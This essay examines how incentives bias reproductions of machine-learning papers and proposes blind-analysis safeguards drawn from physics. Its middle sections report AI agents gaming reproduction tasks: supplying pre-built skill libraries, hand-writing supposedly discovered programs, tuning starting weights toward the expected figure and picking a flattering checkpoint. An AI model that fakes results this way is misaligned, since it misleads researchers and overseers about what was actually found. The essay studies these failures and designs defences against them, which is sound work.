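If an agent honestly reports about 83.6 in seven of eight attempts and in the other searches until it finds a match, the matching attempt gets an advantage of $A = 1$ and each honest attempt gets $A = -1/7$. Training then makes searching more likely and honest reporting less likely, although the honest attempts had the right answer. Even if every published number were correct, an agent would get more reward by trying several seeds than by running one, so it could learn the habit from papers with correct numbers and apply it to papers with wrong ones.

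Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, use this version of GRPO with eight attempts per task, but a reward designed to avoid the problem. Their Replica tasks ask an agent to recreate 310 figures from 100 papers. For each task, the agent gets the paper with the figure blacked out, an hour, and a seventh of a GPU. If the full experiment won't fit these limits, the agent should run a faithful smaller version.

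A judge, which is GPT-5.5 running in Codex, can see the original figure. It can also inspect and rerun the agent's code. It gives five marks between 0 and 1, and their average is the reward:

$$R = \frac{\text{resemblance} + \text{support for the claim} + \text{faithful method} + \text{use of computing} + \text{integrity}}{5}$$

The judge follows a marking guide that another model writes for each task. Falck and colleagues hid the figure from that model so that the guide would focus on the paper's claim rather than exact values. The agent never has access to the guide.

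A faked figure that looks perfect might get full marks for the first two items and nothing for the rest, for a total of 0.4. An honest, well-designed experiment that contradicts the paper might get the reverse, for a total of 0.6. So the reward can favour an honest failure over a fake success, unlike a reward for matching alone. But an honest experiment that agrees with the paper can get 1, so an agent can still gain by trying another seed or picking a convenient checkpoint, unless the judge notices and takes off marks.

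Hiding the figure also doesn't hide the answer completely. The agent can still read the rest of the paper, which often explains what the figure is supposed to show. It also has internet access, and the underlying models have probably seen some of these well-known papers in training. Falck and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because they are interested in how an agent does the experiment and the judge can look for signs that it downloaded the original figure.

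Falck and colleagues give several examples of agents building the expected result into the experiment:

- A figure from the Voyager paper tests whether skills that a program learned earlier help it with new crafting tasks. The best attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a ready-made library that already included skills for solving those tasks, so the program never had to learn them.
- A figure from the Darwin-Gödel Machine paper tests whether improvements found by a self-modifying program carry over to other settings. One of the comparison agents skipped the search for improvements and wrote the supposedly discovered program by hand.
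- An older paper shows a neural network learning to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, GPT-5.5 chose starting weights and extra training signals that pushed the network toward the rhythm, then selected a checkpoint that showed it.

In the last example, the agent had never seen the target figure but could still tune toward it, because it knew roughly what the figure should look like.

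Faraday, the agent that Falck and colleagues trained, is a fairly small model that uses Codex as a tool. On the rhythm task, Codex began to build the network by hand when training failed, and Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Falck and colleagues picked all these examples from the tasks where Faraday beat the other agents by the widest margins, so the examples don't show how often any of the agents behave this way.

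Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of its training tasks and 60% of new ones. On the training tasks, for which Falck and colleagues report the five scores separately, its lead came mostly from more thorough experiments, better support for the claim and closer resemblance to the original figure. It scored about the same as Claude on integrity and faithfulness to the method. The reward seems to have brought the agent closer to published results without making it less honest, at least according to the judge's scores.

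It is uncertain how reliable the judge is. Falck and colleagues asked researchers to rank attempts at ten tasks, deliberately choosing difficult cases where their judge disagreed with a simpler one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's rankings agreed with the researchers' at 0.19, and the researchers agreed with each other at only 0.30. In another comparison, limited to attempts where the judge strongly favoured Faraday, people preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases.

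They also tried to improve GPT-5.5 by rewriting its instructions 24 times using the judge's feedback. The final instructions listed the specific failures from earlier attempts, but scores barely improved. If this holds more generally, telling an agent not to take shortcuts may not be enough to stop it.

### Which results get a second look

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge used agents on a much larger scale. Abubakar Abid described it in August 2026 in *What we learned by reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the challenge used a language model as a judge, with instructions not to rely on the agents' assessments of their own work. The organisers then rechecked every claim that a paper's result was false.

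Salunkhe and colleagues don't mention a similar check on results that the agents confirmed. If there was none, the challenge had the same bias as a person who looks for bugs only after a miss. Suppose the agents wrongly confirm 100 results and wrongly reject another 100. Rechecking only the rejections could correct all 100 false rejections, but the false confirmations would remain, and they all favour the papers.

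It makes sense to recheck rejections first, because wrongly announcing that a paper is false can harm its authors and there are probably far fewer rejections than confirmations. The organisers had to withdraw one such claim after a mix-up over units. The same kind of mistake could also make a wrong result look right. Rechecking even a random sample of the confirmations would help estimate how many are wrong.

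### What happens to an honest 83.6

Suppose the published 85.0 is too high and an agent runs the method correctly, gets 83.6 and reports it. The outcome depends on the design:

| Design | Outcome for the agent |
|---|---|
| Paper-replication | It can't finish unless its own rule allows a gap of 1.4 points |
| RECLAIM with the default 5% tolerance | The run counts as a reproduction of 85.0 |
| RECLAIM with a tolerance of 0.3 points | The run counts as a partial result, with a score of 6 or 7 |
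| Replica | It can get full marks for method, computing and integrity, but may lose marks for disagreeing with the paper |

The agent gets no credit in any of these cases for finding that the published number is wrong. The ICML challenge at least let agents report that a result was false, but a list of the false results they caught doesn't show how many other false results they matched.

How strongly an agent's match supports a published number depends on how often the agent would match a wrong one, and none of these designs measures that. In RECLAIM, nobody reproduced the papers by hand to find out which published numbers were wrong. Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers so that people could rate the attempts more easily, and they think this also largely kept out results that don't replicate. They say a larger version of Replica would need judges that can recognise such results, and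 agents that test for them properly and report them honestly.

To measure how often agents match a wrong number, researchers could take results that several groups have confirmed, change the published numbers by a point or two, and give the altered papers to agents. If an agent matched 98% of the true numbers and 80% of the altered ones, its matches would be very weak evidence that a published number is right, even though its success rate on ordinary papers would look excellent.

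## Procedures that keep the target from steering the work

Physicists had this problem long before machine learning researchers did, and the example they mention most often is the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it by watching charged oil drops between two metal plates. His 1913 value was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In a passage quoted in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), Feynman claimed that each later value was a little higher than the one before, until they settled at a higher number. He thought physicists had looked for a reason to reject results far above Millikan's but "didn't look so hard" when their results were close to Millikan's.

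The published values don't really show a slow drift. SciPython lists no new measurement between 1917 and 1928, when an X-ray experiment gave 1.5924 (in units of $10^{-19}$ coulombs), almost the same as Millikan's 1.5920. Other X-ray experiments gave 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031 in 1931, which is slightly above the modern value of 1.6022. A 1935 review, which DavePhD quotes on a question-and-answer site, describes two competing values, Millikan's and one from X-rays, that differed by more than 7 parts in 1,000.

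Feynman's claim about how physicists treated surprising numbers has better support. When Raymond Birge reviewed the physical constants in 1929, he thought the high X-ray value probably contained undetected errors. He left it out and averaged Millikan's value with the X-ray result that agreed with Millikan's.

Another case looks even more like a reproduction that drifts toward its target. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how Einstein and de Haas measured $g$, a number that describes the electron's magnetism, in 1915. Their theory predicted 1 and they got 1.02, but the correct value is about 2. Around the same time, Samuel Barnett independently got 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

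It is harder to show that this happens generally. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, compared about 80 measurements of four particle properties with both the average physicists accepted at the time and the modern average. The measurements fitted the older averages better ($\chi^2$ of 131 against 250, where lower is better). Klein and Roodman say the effect isn't striking, and that experiments may also have agreed because they used the same flawed techniques.

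### How a hidden offset works

In a blind analysis, researchers hide some part of the data or the result from themselves until they have settled how to do the analysis. Frank Dunnington did this in 1932 when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He needed the exact value of an angle in his apparatus to calculate the ratio, so he asked his machinist to make that angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. He didn't find out the true angle until he had finished everything else.

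Modern experiments usually let a computer do the hiding. KTeV, a particle physics experiment that measured a small difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter, had its program display

$$\text{displayed value} = \pm(\text{true value}) + C$$

The program chose the constant $C$ and the sign at random and kept both secret. $C$ was typically several times the size of any value that theorists expected, so the physicists could infer very little from the displayed number. Because $C$ stayed the same, it cancelled when they compared two versions of the analysis. They could see how much a correction had moved the result without knowing whether it had moved toward the value they expected. The secret sign also hid the direction of the change. According to Klein and Roodman, KTeV had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating its errors, but it revealed $C$ only a week before announcing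 the result.

In a 2015 essay in Nature, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to use blind analysis more (Stanford News, 2015).

### Evidence that hiding the answer changes results

William Fairbank's group appeared to have found free quarks, particles that carry a third of an electron's charge. They measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 on small metal spheres, almost exactly what the theory predicted. Other groups couldn't find free quarks, so Fairbank's group added a secret offset to their raw data and repeated the calculations. According to Jeng, the charges were now +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted no major theory.

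A recent measurement of the gravitational constant is closer to a reproduction. Stephan Schlamminger, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), spent ten years repeating a French experiment with the same torsion balance. He worried that he might unconsciously steer his result toward the French one, so a colleague subtracted a secret number from some of the weights and sealed the number in an envelope. NIST reports that Schlamminger was about to open the envelope in 2022 when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, so he postponed opening it. He couldn't see his true result, so his decision can't have depended on whether it agreed with the French one.

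Schlamminger opened the envelope in July 2024, which ended the blinding. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives a value 0.028% below the French one, a gap of about nine times its stated uncertainty. The team spent nearly two more years on the analysis before publishing, and that work wasn't blind, but they still published the discrepancy.

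Blind measurements sometimes agree with earlier ones. In 2021, Fermilab's measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, confirmed an older result from Brookhaven (Fermilab, 2025). *Muon g-2 experiment* (Price, 2025) shows a formula for the measurement that includes a factor for removing the blinding.

None of these cases shows what the same people would have found without blinding, except perhaps Fairbank's. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which asked AI agents to reproduce results from 20 astrophysics papers with the answers removed from the text. When the answers were left in, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher because they copied the numbers, often after several failed attempts. This shows that hiding the target prevents copying, but not how much it reduces subtler kinds of tuning.

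Nobody seems to have tested whether people who reproduce machine learning papers get different results when they work blind. The case for blinding these reproductions rests on the physics, agents and arithmetic discussed in the earlier sections.

### Hiding the score from a machine learning reproducer

The simplest method is for a colleague to black out the results in the paper before the reproducer reads it. Replica did something similar with its figures. This takes about an hour, but it works only if the reproducer hasn't already seen the number.

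A hidden offset works even if the reproducer has seen the published number. A colleague keeps the correct answers for the test photographs, and the reproducer sends them the model's labels. The colleague's program adds a secret number $C$ to the accuracy before reporting it. With $C = -4.4$, the first run's 83.6 appears as 79.2. If the colleague drew $C$ from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points, the reproducer can tell only that the true accuracy is probably between 69 and 89.

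The validation score needs the same offset, because it is usually close to the test score and would reveal roughly what that score is. The reproducer can use the shifted validation score to choose a learning rate, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change which is highest. A secret sign is less practical here, because the reproducer couldn't tell a good setting from a bad one.

Blinding protects honest people from their own expectations, but it does little to stop someone who wants to cheat, because anyone can download the answers for a popular test set and work out the real accuracy.

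The reproducer should also freeze the code and settings before the colleague reveals anything. One way to prove this is to publish a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is edited. A hash with a reliable date shows when the plan existed but not what its author had already seen. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), a study of models that complete computer-aided designs, handles this well. It froze a test with a hash and a timestamp, then disclosed that the results for one of the two models it compares had already been seen.

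### Budgets, audits and tolerances

Before the first run, the reproducer should also set a limit on how much debugging to do. A list of checks is better than a number of hours, because it is easier to verify that someone read every file twice than that they concentrated for 40 hours. The drawback of setting the amount in advance is that some of the work goes into programs with no bugs. The reproducer can also reach the limit while a bug remains, and then has to report the result anyway, along with any known problems.

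Matches should get the same audit as misses. The invented figures from the section on selective debugging, where half of all first attempts had a bug, show how much this can help. Suppose an audit finds and fixes every bug:

| Programs audited | Matches per 100 if the number is right | Matches per 100 if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that miss | 82 | 19 | 4.3 |
| All | 80 | 10 | 8 |

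Auditing the matches barely reduces the number of true confirmations but nearly halves the false ones. Real audits miss some bugs, so the gain would be smaller. Someone who can't audit every program can pick a random sample, ideally before seeing any scores. If the audit happens while scores are hidden, matches and misses automatically get the same scrutiny, because nobody knows which programs match.

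The tolerance should come from the measured spread between seeds. If the published number $P$ comes from a single run and the reproducer's $n$ runs have average $\bar{Y}$ and standard deviation $s$, a reasonable rule is to count a match when

$$|\bar{Y} - P| \le t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $t$ is a standard statistical factor, 2.26 for ten runs, chosen so that a faithful reproduction of an honestly reported number passes 95% of the time. With $s = 0.5$, the tolerance is 1.2 points, four times the 0.3 points in the running example. An average of 83.6 over ten runs still misses 85.0, though the same average over five runs would have passed, because fewer runs give a wider tolerance.

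The weakness of this rule is that a badly written program whose scores vary twice as much gets twice the tolerance. The reproducer can limit this by setting a maximum tolerance in advance. A match also means only that the two numbers are compatible, and a method whose true average is 84.3 would usually pass.

Fixed percentage tolerances are simpler. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) grades agents' numbers with tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, and a separate program applies them, so an agent can't declare its own success. But a fixed percentage doesn't reflect how much scores vary between seeds.

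### Debugging without the final score

A reproducer can find many bugs without knowing the accuracy at all. If the photographs show ten kinds of animal, an untrained model should give each label a probability of about one in ten. Its loss, by the usual formula, should then be

$$-\ln(1/10) \approx 2.30$$

A starting loss far from the expected value suggests a mistake in the labels, the starting weights or the loss calculation. The model should also be able to memorise a few dozen training photographs perfectly.

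Both bugs in the two-bug example would probably show up in checks like these. The reproducer could find bug A by looking at the prepared photographs just before they enter the model, as OpenAI's team did when they found that the fish were missing. They could find bug B by looking for duplicates between the training and test photographs.

If the paper prints a learning curve, which shows how the score changes during training, the colleague can share the first half of the curve and hide the rest. These checks take little computing time, but they miss bugs that affect only the last stages of training or the final scoring. A curve can also mislead if a bug in the authors' program produced it.

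Most papers report several numbers, so the colleague can release some for debugging and keep the rest for a final check. The baseline's accuracy is a good one to release, because a large gap there points to a fault in the shared code. Withholding the other numbers leaves the reproducer with less to debug with. Those numbers work as a test only once, since a reproducer who sees them, changes the program and looks again is tuning toward them.

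### A second team and a complete log

Having another team rebuild the method separately takes the most work of these measures, roughly doubling the total. It exposes ordinary bugs well, because two teams are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. It is less reliable against bias if both teams know the target. Barnett, for example, was independent only until he heard what Einstein and de Haas had found. Both teams may also misread a vague sentence in the paper in the same way.

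Klein and Roodman describe how to combine blinding with a second team. Each team starts with its own secret offset, so the teams can't compare results as they go. When both have finished, they switch to a common secret offset. If one team's program averages 83.6 and the other's still has bug A and averages 82.3, the teams will see a difference of 1.3 points and can look for the cause without knowing which result is closer to 85.0.

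Keeping a log of every run and change takes much less work. The program that launches each run should write the entry before training starts, so that the log includes disappointing runs too. The reproducer should add the reason for each change before seeing its effect on the score. Readers can then see how many attempts preceded a match, which they need to know to judge it.

Someone has to read the log, because a reader who has only the paper can't tell whether it reports only the run with the best test score. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a language model checks for this in the work of an automated research system, given the finished paper along with the code and logs of every attempt.

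### A protocol for the running example

Here is how these measures could fit together for one reproducer and one colleague.

1. The colleague blacks out every accuracy in the paper except the baseline's, keeps the test answers, and notes that 85.0 came from a single run.
2. The reproducer lists the choices that the paper leaves open, with the options for each, and decides to choose between them by validation score. They also fix the list of bug checks, the seeds (1 to 10) and the tolerance formula. They give the colleague a dated copy of this plan.
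3. The reproducer trains the model once. The colleague's program reports the accuracy with the secret offset and records the run in the log.
4. The reproducer works through the whole list of checks. They keep any fix with a good reason behind it, whatever it does to the score.
5. Someone outside the project audits the code, still without knowing the result. The reproducer then fixes any bugs they find and freezes the code and settings.
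6. The reproducer runs all ten seeds and calculates the tolerance.
7. The colleague reveals the offset, the 85.0 and the paper's results on other datasets, all at once.
8. Any later changes go in a separate part of the report.

The first program has both bugs, as before, and the reproducer happens to find bug A first. Leaving out the variation between seeds, the scores would be:

| Stage | Score the reproducer sees | True accuracy |
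|---|---|---|
| First run | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| After fixing bug A | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| After fixing bug B | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Average of ten seeds | 79.2 | 83.6 |

Someone who could see the true accuracy would have been tempted to stop at 84.9. The blinded reproducer sees 80.5 and can't tell how close the true accuracy is to the published number, so they keep checking and find the leaked photographs. They might still have missed the leak, since blinding doesn't make anyone better at finding bugs.

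The average misses 85.0 by 1.4 points, more than the tolerance of 1.2. The report should say that the method, built from the paper's description, averaged 83.6% over ten seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83.2 to 84.0, and that variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the gap. It shouldn't say that the paper is wrong, because the original experiment may have included a step the paper doesn't mention.

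The reproducer should publish the plan, the frozen code, all ten scores, the full log and the results on the other datasets. They should also show how much each open choice changes the score, including the options they rejected. If they then ask the authors for the original settings, or test whether choosing a checkpoint by its test score adds 1.4 points, they can report that work as an investigation of the gap, but the main result stays at 83.6.

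Details that seem minor may help someone else find the cause. Schlamminger's team measured gravity in two ways and published the differences between the results. Within months, *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026) used those differences to argue that a constant extra twisting force fits the data better than an error that grows with the force. In the running example, the equivalent would be publishing the loss curves and the model's label for every test photograph.

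If the average had come out at 84.9, the reproducer should publish all the same things.

### Objections

Reproducers usually know the published number, often because it is the reason they chose the paper. That is a good reason not to rely on blacking out the paper's results, but the reproducer's own score can still be hidden, as Schlamminger's result was even though he knew the French value all along.

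AI agents may know the published number from training. When Ye and colleagues had agents guess without running code, they got between 1.8% and 8.3% of the answers right, depending on the model. Disguising the task can help. In *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), models recalled far fewer published chemical properties when the molecules had disguised names and notation, but their predictions also got worse. When *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) hid gene names from Claude, 16% of its top 20 picks for drug targets changed, yet it found just as many of the known targets. A famous image collection would be difficult to disguise from an agent that has to train a model on it, so keeping the test answers and the score outside the agent's reach is more practical.

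A more serious complaint is that blinding slows debugging, because a reproducer who can't see that a program scores 40% may waste days on it. Klein and Roodman say that in their examples the work slowed only because people checked more carefully before they looked, though they advocate the method. They are more concerned about the risk of missing something obvious, and quote a physicist who overlooked a signal he could have seen on the first day. For a reproduction, the colleague could agree to warn the reproducer whenever the true accuracy is below 70%. This would catch a badly broken program and reveal almost nothing about whether a working one is near 85.0.

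Blinding probably isn't worth the trouble for someone who only wants a working baseline. It makes the most sense when the reproducer plans to announce whether a published number holds up.

The procedures can also fail. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes an experiment whose designers planned not to look at any results until all sixty training runs had finished. But their software scored each model as it finished, and they saw the outcomes before making a correction and reaching a verdict. They disclosed this and report no change to the scientific plan in response to the results, but readers have to take their word for it. An evaluation in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) did better, because nobody examined its results until all the votes were in.

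A log can also be selective, because a reproducer might try twenty seeds on a laptop, find a good one and start the official log with that run. Automatic logging doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the machine it runs on. If a colleague holds the only copy of the test answers, only that colleague can score a run, so the count of scored runs is complete. With a public test set, readers can guard against a lucky seed by asking for a few runs with seeds that someone else picks after the code is frozen.
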